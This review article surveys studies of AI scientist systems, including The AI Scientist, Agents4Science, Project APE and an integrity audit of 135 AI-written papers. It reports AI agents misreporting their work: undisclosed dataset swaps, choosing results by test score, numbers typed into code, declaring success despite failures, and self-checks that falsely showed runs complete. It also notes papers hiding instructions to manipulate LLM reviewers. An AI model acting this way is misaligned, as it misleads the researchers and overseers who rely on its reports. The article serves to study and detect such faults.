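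The researchers gave some examples the wrong labels to detect leaks of test data. If 30% of the test labels were wrong, for instance, a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 70%, and a much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. The AI Scientist scored above this kind of limit in five of 20 runs, and three of those scores were 100%. In these runs it had often used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, but it had not trained on the test data. The final paper sometimes didn't mention the change to the dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper.

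These substitutions would badly mislead readers into thinking that a method had succeeded on data it was never run on. They would be hard to catch by checking the arithmetic, since the reported score could be correct for the substitute data.

The test of metrics gave a milder result. The researchers defined two equally reasonable metrics for scoring predictions and arranged the data so that one would make the predictions look better. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the two. The AI Scientist reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had devised.

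The most serious problem was how the systems selected which results to report. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one part of the data, use a second part to choose between versions, and use a third, the test set, only once at the end. Choosing between versions by their test scores favors those that scored well by luck. If ten methods are each really 70% accurate and a researcher tests them all on 1,000 examples, the best will typically score about 72%.

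Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments to choose from. In the original sets, the experiment that did best in training also had the best test score, and the AI Scientist chose it 82% of the time. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The AI Scientist chose the same experiment only 31.5% of the time. In 49% of cases it chose the experiment that had done worst in training but now had the best test score, which it had never chosen from the original sets. Agent Laboratory showed the same bias less strongly.

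### What the logs add

A paper that reports only the best experiment may look the same whether its authors ran one experiment or 50. Luo and colleagues therefore measured how much easier these faults are to detect with access to the code and logs. For each fault, they assembled 100 cases with it and 100 without, then asked an LLM judge to identify which cases had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

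| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the judge did little better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it caught 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound cases. Suppose one paper in five has a fault of this kind. If the judge passes a paper after reading only the text, the chance of a fault drops from 20% to 19%. If the judge has also read the logs and code, the chance drops to about 7%. However, about 60% of its warnings would be false, so someone would need to check them.

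Real faults may be harder to find than those in the test. Leaked data and misused metrics were rare in the systems' actual work, so the researchers added many of those faults by hand and altered the logs to match. They also did not test human referees, who might notice more in a paper than this judge did. Logs help only if they are complete. The AI Scientist automatically records the code, results and error messages of every version it tries, which makes complete logs easy to keep. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require such records with every paper from an AI scientist system.

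### Older models and newer systems

AI companies have since replaced the models behind all these results. Both Siegen studies used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the workshop papers date from early 2025. Luo and colleagues ran the AI Scientist later that year and used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code, because Anthropic was retiring the system's usual model. Stronger models probably crash less often and invent fewer numbers than these failure rates suggest. Selection of results by test score may be more likely to persist, because the pipeline shows the test scores to the model that makes the choice. A better model might disregard the scores, but it would take a new test to find out.

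In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (August 2026), Ravideshik and Kejriwal compared papers written on the same 15 research proposals by both versions of the AI Scientist, two other systems from 2024, and FARS, a newer commercial system that runs several AI agents together. The only judges were three LLMs, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded the papers from 1 to 5. FARS averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the judge, while the other systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.87.

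The design favoured FARS, which had written the proposals. For each proposal, a language model also merged three of the AI Scientist's papers into one, which may have made the result less coherent. Claude and Gemini ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, but GPT-5.4's rankings had a correlation of only about 0.32 with either of theirs. Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat the agreement between Claude and Gemini as evidence that the grades are reliable, although the two models could share blind spots. The grades also don't show whether FARS's results would replicate. *Into the Unknown*, an integrity audit of 135 papers written by 2026 models, gives more direct evidence about whether newer systems report their work truthfully.

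## Agents4Science 2025: a conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference on 22 October 2025, took submissions from anyone, in any field, as long as an AI had done most of the work. Sakana's team, by contrast, had chosen which three papers human reviewers would see. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised the conference. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) explains that other venues ban AI co-authors and that researchers often hide how they use AI. Both make it hard to find out how good AI is at research.

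Every accepted paper named an AI model as its first author. People could suggest ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the rules of Agents4Science left the coding, figures and writing to the AI. Authors had to disclose the AI's share of the work by grading each of four stages from A (people did at least 95%) to D (AI did at least 95%): forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing data, and writing. Authors could not reply to their reviewers or revise their papers. The organisers published every complete submission, including rejected ones, with its reviews.

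For 56.7% of submissions, authors reported that AI did most of the work at every stage. In the rest, people led at least one stage, usually an early one, so some papers are only loosely AI-authored.

### Cheap checks on every paper, expert readers for a few

The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 that were incomplete. Three LLM reviewers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the LLM reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

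| Check | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 315 | 62 rejected |
| Web search for each reference | 253 | 142 papers had at least one suspect reference |
| Scan for hidden instructions to the reviewers | 253 | 2 papers tried to manipulate them |
| Three LLM reviewers | 253 | 79 reached the cut-off |
| Human expert | 79 | 48 accepted, with the LLM reviews also considered |

Screening papers with LLM reviewers first is a sensible way to find good ones when experts are scarce. The experts read 79 papers instead of 253, and the organisers accepted 61% of the 79. That percentage is roughly the predictive value of a pass from the LLM reviewers, but it may be inflated because the organisers used the LLM reviews again in the final decision.

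But the experts read none of the 174 papers below the cut-off, so nobody knows how many good papers the LLM reviewers rejected. The experts' opinions of the other 79 can't tell us, because those papers were selected for their high scores. A small random sample would have allowed a rough estimate. Suppose experts had also read 20 of the 174 papers, chosen at random, and found two worth accepting. The best estimate would then be about 17 good papers among the 174, with a wide plausible range of 2 to 55.

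### How the LLM reviewers scored

The 253 papers received an average score of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.2 from Gemini. All three models scored every paper, so Gemini's higher scores did not favour one paper over another as long as they were raised equally for all. They did make the cut-off easier to reach, since a paper with a 6 from Gemini needed an average of only 3 from the other two.

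Experts also reviewed 79 of the papers. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. The maximum score was 6, so if Gemini scored every paper higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most 3.3. The LLM reviewers had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0. Regression to the mean would explain part of the drop from the LLM scores to the experts' scores.

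The organisers had adjusted the reviewers' instructions until the reviewers' scores tracked human scores on papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference. Those were ordinary conference papers from 2022 and 2025, and AI-authored papers may have different kinds of flaws.

The LLM reviewers caught real mistakes. All three noticed that one paper contradicted itself about which gene was the best marker of a disease's course, and one found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. But Gemini called another paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper reported only the good results.

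### References and hidden instructions

The reference checker searched the web for a match to each reference, using its title and other details. It found no problem in 111 of the 253 papers, or about 44%. The organisers posted a public notice beside each of the other papers, with examples of the flagged references.

A search can miss an obscure but real source, so a missing match does not prove that an AI invented the reference. A match is also weak evidence that the reference is appropriate, because the checker did not test whether the source supported the claim. Some authors reported that many of the references their models produced were invented or only loosely relevant. The check was still useful because it required few resources, covered every complete paper, and gave readers a specific problem they could look up themselves.

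The scan for manipulation looked for text aimed at the LLM reviewers, such as an instruction to give a high score. The organisers rejected the two papers in which it found such text. Others may have contained manipulation too, since the scan could detect only certain kinds. It would not have flagged a paper whose author had learned what LLM reviewers rate highly and written accordingly.

### Did more human help make better papers?

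Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that higher-quality work tended to involve people more.

The numbers are too small to be sure that the AI's share of the work affected acceptance. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and seven acceptances. If the AI's share made no difference, we would expect about 11 of the 59 to be accepted, and seven or fewer would be accepted by chance roughly one time in ten. The classification is also uncertain, since *The Denario project* (2025), whose own system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts only five fully AI-generated papers among the 48 accepted. Under a looser definition, which requires only that AI did most of the work at every stage, AI papers were almost as common among acceptances (55.3%) as among submissions.

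Even a clear difference would not prove that human help improved the papers. Teams that supervised their AI closely may also have been more experienced or picked better questions. As with Sakana's workshop paper, acceptance does not show that the results would replicate.

### The code audit

Agents4Science audited submitted code, though the organisers' report on the conference does not mention it. The conference's *Paper Submissions* page describes an "agentic audit", in which an AI agent inspected the code that authors submitted. Four of the published audits concern papers that Agents4Science (2025) lists as accepted, and they show how the process worked.

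One accepted paper trained a neural network to make investment decisions about office buildings. Its severity rating in Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* is "high" because the code that evaluated the network used only the last layer and skipped the two before it. The AI auditor concluded that the reported results were invalid, but it appears not to have run the code. By the auditor's own figures, the last layer takes 64 numbers and the code gave it 14, so the program should have stopped with an error instead of producing wrong results.

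Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on a paper about one researcher's 37 days of work with an AI confirms that four counts in the paper, including a total of 1,082,182 words, exactly match the stored output files. The auditor could not check another claim, about how readers react to AI-assisted writing, because the authors had not supplied the code for it. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on a third paper, which simulated a society of AI agents, notes that the code matches the described method. But the auditor had no result files to compare with the paper and could not run the code without paid access to a language model. Both reports are dated 2024, before the conference existed.

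The fourth paper, which won one of the three best-paper awards, described a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether LLM reviewers notice. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates it "high" risk, partly for good reasons. The results were on an outside website, and there was no code for calculating the paper's statistics. But the auditor also claimed that GPT-5 does not exist and listed this as a critical problem, although GPT-5 was one of the three models that had reviewed the paper.

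The four integrity audits were based on reading files, and none describes a re-run of the experiments. They also seem to have had little influence on acceptance. The audit of the prize-winning paper is dated 14 October, nine days after the organisers announced their decisions.

### What happened when outsiders ran the code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked all 27 accepted papers that had code available and a sample of 27 rejected ones. A coding agent listed each paper's numerical results, compared them with the code and logs, and ran the code when reading it was not enough. Chen and colleagues call every mismatch a fabrication, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

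They found at least one mismatch in 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59%) and 22 of the 27 rejected ones (81%). With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance. In one submission, the authors defined the success rate as the share of trials that reached the goal, but the code just added random noise to 85%.

Human experts checked 144 mismatches that the agent reported in 30 papers from the conference and three AI scientist systems, and confirmed 142. They did not look for mismatches the agent missed, so the true number may be higher. The method can't be used on the other 21 accepted papers because they had no code available. Depending on how many of those 21 contained a mismatch, the share of all accepted papers with one was between a third and 77%.

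The conference's LLM reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 (14%) of the 1,027 mismatches the agent found in the 38 affected papers. When they did catch something, they had usually noticed a contradiction within the paper. They couldn't have caught a success rate typed into the code this way, because it leaves no contradiction in the text.

Newer systems may do better. Chen and colleagues found mismatches in only 10% of 30 papers by FARS, the commercial system from 2026, but those papers may also differ from the conference papers in topic and difficulty.

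All of this work was reproduction. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the organisers replicated any of the 48 accepted papers, and no replication by anyone else is known.

### One accepted paper and three failures

The conference received only the papers that authors chose to submit. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes the work that led to one of them. Six AI agents developed ideas and planned experiments, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out the experiments. Trehan and Chopra began with more than 135 published papers, had the system combine pairs of them into new ideas, and chose four ideas to pursue after consulting the original papers' authors.

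Three of the four failed. One was meant to combine two published methods for training an AI to plan ahead. The training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler one that no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra also found that the models tended to declare success despite obvious failures. People stopped most of the failed experiments; otherwise, the system might have written up some of them as successes.

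The fourth idea became a paper on why one method fails to detect attempts to bypass an AI model's safety rules. The LLM reviewers gave it a 6 and two 4s, the human expert gave it a 4, and the organisers accepted it. It was the easiest of the four ideas to carry out because it involved analysing existing models' answers rather than training a new model. Feasibility probably influenced the conference's papers much as it influenced SCORE's replications.

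If every team had made four attempts for each paper it submitted, the 253 submissions would represent about 1,000 attempts. The disclosure grades covered only the submitted papers, so a reader could not tell a system that usually works from one that works a quarter of the time and whose owner discards the failures. Sakana's team discarded most of its system's write-ups, but it reported how many the system had produced.

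The grades depend on how authors judge their own role. Trehan and Chopra gave the writing a D and said that humans did only a final check and minor copy-editing. Elsewhere in their report, they describe two rounds of editing with the AI, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. They also say the paper passed the conference's code audit, but the four audits described above give levels of concern rather than a pass or fail, and a high level did not keep a paper out.

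### Critics and organisers

Some researchers objected to the whole idea. In the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called it at worst "an unfunny parody of what science is meant to be". Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra argued, as Pennock does, that an AI can't be an author because nobody can hold it accountable. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University argued that language models are poorly suited to reviewing research because it happens at the edge of what people know, where the models are least reliable. The LLM reviewers' record on mismatches supports her doubts, but their main weakness there was that they relied on the text and not the code, and better access to the code might fix that.

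In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, said they were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". Min Min Fong, an economist whose study of car towing in San Francisco won a best-paper award, said her AI kept giving the wrong start date for the policy she was studying. She found the mistake by checking the original source. A reviewer who read only the paper would probably have missed it. The wrong date could have changed the result, since the study compared towing before and after the policy.

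James Zou, one of the organisers, told Science News that the conference was an experiment. The organisers predicted beforehand that both AI authors and AI reviewers would make mistakes, asked outsiders to look for them, and never promised that the papers would be right. This defence is strong because the organisers published the rejected papers and all the reviews. Chen and colleagues could not have measured the mistakes without them, and ordinary conferences rarely make such measurement possible. The defence supports the conference as a source of data, but gives no reason to trust any particular paper in it.

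### Later venues

The International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS) took place in Beijing a month later. It had a separate track for AI scientists. It also gave an award chosen by an AI reviewer, according to Zhang (2025), who won it. In ICAIS's own review pipeline, three specialised AI reviewers read each paper.

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested that pipeline in *MLReplicate*. They summarised eight prize-winning papers from ICML, another machine learning conference, and asked six AI systems to write a paper from each summary. Despite the study's name, they did not replicate any results. Of the 48 planned papers, three were never produced and eight were too short. The ICAIS pipeline accepted ten of the other 37.

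Three human reviewers then read each of the ten papers. They mostly recommended rejection, and 59% of their reviews reported invented or unsupported claims. They knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. The overall ratings from humans and AI correlated at only 0.29, but this is a poor test of agreement because there were only ten papers and all had passed the same filter. As at Agents4Science, no human read the papers that the AI reviewers had rejected.

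One system, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must be invented. Some of its papers still passed the AI reviewers, and the human reviewers liked them slightly better than the other systems' papers. Only a third of the human reviews of its papers reported invented or unsupported claims, the lowest share for any system. Human readers can also fail to notice that an experiment was never run if they have only the paper. The systems mostly used older models such as GPT-4o, but a model that writes better would not make invented results easier to spot.

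As of August 2026, the website of Agents4Science, formally the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025, had no announcement of a second edition. The nearest equivalent that year was a competition for AI scientist systems at AI4Science (2026), a workshop at ICML.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more careful kind of code audit that a conference has since tried. AI agents check the submitted code and run experiments to compare the output with the paper. People decide which of the reported problems are real, the authors respond to those, and the agents and human reviewers reassess the paper. Running everything may cost more than a conference can afford, and a failed run may point to a fault in the code. But the authors' responses can remove false alarms that an automatic audit leaves in place. At Agents4Science,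 for example, an author could have told the auditor that GPT-5 exists. For an AI-authored paper, this requires a person who understands the code well enough to answer.

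## Project APE: hundreds of economics papers written by AI

At Agents4Science, outsiders could check only the papers whose authors had supplied code. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) publishes the code and data for every paper its AI agents write, so checkers could draw a random sample from a complete list. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab started the project because nobody rigorously evaluates most of the world's policies, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026).

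The archive held 651 papers when an economist downloaded it in March 2026. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) analysed 912 in April, and *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) counted 1,000 on 13 April. The archive had grown by about 350 papers in less than three weeks.

### From policy question to finished paper

Claude Code runs the pipeline. It looks for a policy that took effect in some places but not others, turns it into a research question, and downloads public data such as census figures or labour statistics. It then writes the analysis in R, a statistics language, produces the tables and figures, and drafts the paper.

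According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, the agents commit a research plan to the public version history before the analysis, and time stamps there show the order. The time stamps can't show whether an agent had already looked at the data when it wrote the plan.

Each draft passes through six stages: advice from several models, a check of any economic theory, a check of the tables and figures, a check of the prose, simulated referee reports, and revision. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* lists 11 models from seven companies that share this work with Claude Code, so that no model evaluates its own output. The lab also scans the code for invented data and runs what it calls replication tests. These are presumably reproductions, since they start from the paper's own materials. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent is supposed to switch to another question.

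Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, still criticize APE for doing too little to check whether its questions are feasible. They built a rival system in which a person chooses the question. When they gave a model an audit of the dataset, 87% of the questions it proposed were feasible, compared with 41% when they gave it only the dataset's name and the general topic. But they did not test APE's questions.

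None of these steps makes a paper fit to guide policy. The lab releases the papers and code "for research and educational purposes", and SourcePulse cautions in its summary of the archive that AI-generated research needs rigorous validation by people.

### A tournament against published articles

Project APE compares its papers with each other and with 43 recent articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. For each pair, an LLM judge picks the better paper without being told which papers are AI-generated. It judges the pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour a paper based on its position.

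A rating system called TrueSkill then updates each paper's estimated quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The ranking uses μ − 3σ, which rewards a consistent record. A paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 15, so it ranks below a paper with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 2, which scores 19. In April the tournament held about 50 matches a day. At that rate, with 1,000 papers, each would be in a match about once every ten days on average.

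Human articles won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers in Li's data. In early March, the AI papers had won only 4.7% to 7.6% of such matches, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter. The papers may have improved, but the lab also changed the judge between February and April, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

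The judge's instructions are to reward original questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak methods and failed placebo tests. A placebo test looks for an effect where the policy could not have had one. The judge can apply these standards only to what a paper reports. If the code dropped half the states by mistake but the text describes a sensible analysis, the paper can still win. Rankings are also relative, so if every APE paper contained the same coding error, their order would not change.

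The lab adds "virtual losses" to the record of any paper that fails its integrity checks, so the ranking reflects some evidence about the code. But a reader who sees only a low score can't tell whether the paper failed a check or its question was dull.

### Familiar methods and weaker ideas

Li found that 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human ones. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed over the same period in places that did not. It assumes that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount. If exam scores rise by five points in a school district that starts texting study reminders and by three in a district that doesn't, the estimated effect is two points.

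The concentration probably arises because the pipeline searches for the kind of policy change that suits this method. This concentration helps checkers, who could use one checklist for about three quarters of the archive. But if the agents tend to make the same mistake in applying the method, that mistake could affect hundreds of papers.

Li mainly wanted to find out whether AI papers lose because of weak ideas or weak execution. A language model condensed each abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that left out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The average was 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite graded execution from the full text, giving human papers an average of 4.38 out of 5 and AI papers 3.84. The AI papers were about as good as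 the human papers on robustness checks but much weaker at explaining why a policy had its effect. Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71% of the overall difference to ideas, which is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps. The gaps are on separate scales, so this doesn't show that better ideas would eliminate 71% of the shortfall in the tournament. The models that graded the ideas were also trained on journal prestige, and all the human papers came from prestigious journals. Gemini graded the text and not the code, so "execution" here means the analysis as the paper describes it.

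Zampa examined whether the agents do better on well-trodden topics. The study used a language model to place each abstract among 1.67 million other economics abstracts, with similar texts close together, and looked at its 100 nearest neighbours. A neighbour with similarity *s*, where 1 means identical, adds

exp((s − 1) / τ)

to the paper's score, which is then averaged over the 100. The setting τ (tau) controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. When τ is 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 for only 0.05.

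AI papers in crowded research areas did better in the tournament, while human papers showed no such pattern. Zampa infers that the agents write better papers when there is more existing research to imitate, because a judge that preferred familiar topics should have favoured familiar human papers too. But the data included only 41 human papers, compared with 981 AI papers. A simple correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant among 41 papers, compared with 0.06 among 981, so the study could easily have missed the same pattern in the human papers. Zampa also calls the evidence suggestive. Tournament scores can't show whether APE's papers on unusual topics contain more errors.

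### A false alarm about selective reporting

Cunningham used the archive to test whether the agents picked out significant results. He sent all 651 papers to OpenAI's models for analysis, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. Researchers usually call an effect significant when the estimate is at least about twice its standard error. If authors keep trying analyses until one is significant, too many results end up just past that threshold. Cunningham found a spike there and concluded that the agents had been picking out significant results.

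Three days later he retracted the claim. He had calculated the ratios using estimates and standard errors that the papers had rounded. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives exactly 2, although the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 1 to 5. When he dropped the ratios of exactly 2, his measure of the spike fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no spike. Kranz and Pütz, in *Methods Matter*, had examined the same problem in papers by human economists. They left out coarsely rounded results, whereas earlier studies had filled in the missing digits at random.

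The corrected result is mildly reassuring, but agents can also select in ways that leave no spike. In *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham (2026) gave 300 agents the same data on minimum wages and employment in US states. Some first read a short summary of studies that found job losses, some read about studies that found no effect, and the rest read neither. When 150 agents had to use one form of difference-in-differences, the three groups produced similar estimates.

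The other 150 could choose between three methods. The agents who had read about job losses chose an older method, two-way fixed effects, about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and on average they found larger job losses. Cunningham doesn't think the older method's known bias was the main cause of this difference. The method let agents study longer periods and use the size of each wage increase, and both choices changed the effect they were estimating. These agents were not writing papers for APE, but both ran on Claude. Anyone who re-ran the agents' code would get the same biased selection of results.

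### Drawing a random sample

No human team is known to have replicated or reproduced a random sample of APE's papers. To draw one, checkers would first choose a date and list every paper in the archive on that day, counting each paper once even if it has several versions. For example, they could sample from the 1,000 papers in the archive on 13 April.

Suppose the checkers want to estimate the share of papers that fail to reproduce, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. The standard formula calls for at most 96 papers, the number needed if half fail. Correcting for the size of the archive reduces this to 88, because the sample would be nearly a tenth of the archive.

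A purely random draw could by chance include very few papers of a less common type. To prevent this, the checkers can divide the archive into groups, called strata, and draw from each separately. Li's percentages imply about 740 difference-in-differences papers and 260 others. Suppose also that an older version of Claude wrote 600 of the papers and a newer one 400, with the same mix of methods. Drawing one paper in ten then gives:

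| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 44 of 444 | 30 of 296 |
| Other methods | 16 of 156 | 10 of 104 |

The checkers can sort the papers within each of these groups by main data source, pick a random starting point among the first ten, and take every tenth paper from there. The sample then covers census data, labour statistics and other sources roughly in proportion to how many papers use them. Splitting the groups again by data source would leave some subgroups with only one or two sampled papers.

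The 100 papers would give a good estimate for the whole archive but a poor one for small groups. Only ten of them would be papers from the newer version that use other methods, so the margin of error for that group would be about 30 percentage points. More precise comparisons require more work. The hours below assume that three people spend one eight-hour day on each paper, which is a planning figure, not a measured average.

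| What the checkers want to know | Papers | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the archive, within 10 points | 88 | 2,112 |
| Separate rates for difference-in-differences and other methods, each within 10 points | 157 | 3,768 |
| Separate rates for all four groups, each within 10 points | 264 | 6,336 |
| Failure rate for the archive, within 5 points | 278 | 6,672 |
| Whether each paper reproduces | 1,000 | 24,000 |

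The smallest of these projects would take one person a little over a year, and checking everything would take about 13 years. AI could do some of the work, but people would still have to lead it. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-led teams were worse at assessing reproducibility than AI-assisted teams, which were no better than teams without AI.

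The second project in the table would include 86 papers that use difference-in-differences and 71 that use other methods. This would oversample the other methods, so the project's overall failure rate would need weighting, like the decision market's. If 20% of the 86 and 40% of the 71 failed, weighting would lower the estimated failure rate for the archive from 29% to 25%.

Papers whose code won't run should stay in the sample and count as failures. Replacing them with papers that do run would bias the sample towards feasible ones, as in SCORE.

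### What re-running the code leaves untested

APE's papers should be easier to reproduce than most. Brodeur et al. (2026) studied papers from journals that enforce data-sharing rules. Nearly all came with cleaned data and code, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the code used to clean it. APE's agents use code to download public data, so a checker can often start from the original data and catch mistakes made during cleaning.

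If all 88 papers in the smallest project reproduced, probably no more than about 3% of the archive would fail to reproduce. But a large share of the papers could still be wrong about cause and effect. Suppose the district that texted reminders also hired tutors that year. The code would give a two-point effect every time anyone ran it, even if the reminders had done nothing.

Checkers could test the assumption behind the estimate by seeing whether scores in the two districts had moved together in earlier years, or by using a different comparison district. They could also try other software, since re-running a paper's own R script would not reveal whether the result depends on the statistical package. Cunningham ran one form of difference-in-differences in six packages with the same data and settings, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 2.38, largely because the packages handled control variables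 differently.

Such robustness checks still wouldn't reveal the tutors. Someone would have to know what else the district did that year, and checking a sample of 88 papers could require knowing this about dozens of policies. A replication would need new data, perhaps from districts that introduced reminders later. If only a few places ever adopted a policy, those data may not exist.

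## Into the Unknown: an integrity audit of 135 AI-written papers

Reproducing 100 of Project APE's papers by hand would take about 2,400 hours. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI judge to check all 135 papers in their collection. They had nine AI agents write 15 papers each, kept the code and logs, and had the judge compare each paper with those records. The results came out in October and cover newer models than most of the earlier tests.

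### Fifteen directions from working scientists

When an AI system picks its own topic, a weak paper may come from a weak idea or from poor execution. Lee and colleagues wanted to test execution, so they asked ten scientists to suggest follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers. All but one of those papers had an author from a US national laboratory. The topics included plasma physics, quantum computing, materials science and colour perception. Each follow-up had to be unpublished as far as the scientist knew, worth publishing if done well, and possible to do entirely on a computer.

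Some directions had a clear target, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements than existing methods need. About half were more open-ended. For example, one was to find out how much noise a quantum computer can have before a particular calculation stops giving the right answer, and the agent had to work out what experiment would settle the question.

The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and a marking checklist from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. For example, one draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version defined this as at least four.

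The agents saw all of these requirements before they started. Each also received the original paper with its code and data, had internet access, and worked without a time limit. When an agent stopped, software restarted it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds. On average, a paper took about 14 hours to write and less than half an hour to judge.

### Three conditions and a strict judge

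The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine models that wrote the papers. It read each paper together with its code and logs, and answered checklist questions about three conditions:

- *Integrity*: the paper describes the work truthfully. Its numbers match the logs, for instance, and the code does what the text describes.
- *Completeness*: the agent delivered everything the instructions required, such as a time-stamped plan and a log of every run.
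- *Sufficiency*: the results meet the standard that the scientist set.

The judge graded every paper four times. A paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it met a condition only if it passed every question about that condition.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Only 21 met the integrity condition, and one of those was also complete. No paper met the scientist's standard.

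| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity question | Papers that passed at least 90% | Average share of integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
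| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Strict grading explains part of this result. There were about 18 integrity questions per paper, and a paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would have only about a 40% chance of passing all 18. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted the papers that passed at least 90% of the questions, which usually allows one failure. By that standard, 31 papers met the integrity condition and 104 still failed.

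All ten extra papers came from the three models that already had some passes. The looser standard made no difference to the other six models, since even the best of them failed about six of the 18 questions in an average paper. If the looser standard applied to all three conditions, at most eight of the 135 papers could have met all three.

### What the agents got wrong

*Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the same papers by Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues, gives typical examples from the judge's written reasons. They illustrate the three most common faults:

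| Fault | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 | The text described a term in the model that the final simulation never used |
| Reported numbers contradicted the records | 85 | The paper reported 400 rounds of training, and the logs showed 320 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not done | 68 | The paper reported runs from ten random starting points, and the agent had done nine |

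Many papers had more than one of these faults. Obvious cheating was much rarer, and only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

The faults also differ in importance. Doing nine runs instead of ten would rarely change a conclusion, but leaving a term out of a simulation could invalidate it. Since either fault makes a paper fail, 114 is the number of papers that misdescribed the work in some way, not the number that reached a wrong answer.

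Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 runs by seven of the agents to find out how such faults arise. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four types of function at two grid sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing results, but the program took its list of experiments from the same incomplete schedule. It therefore reported that 41 of 41 experimental runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

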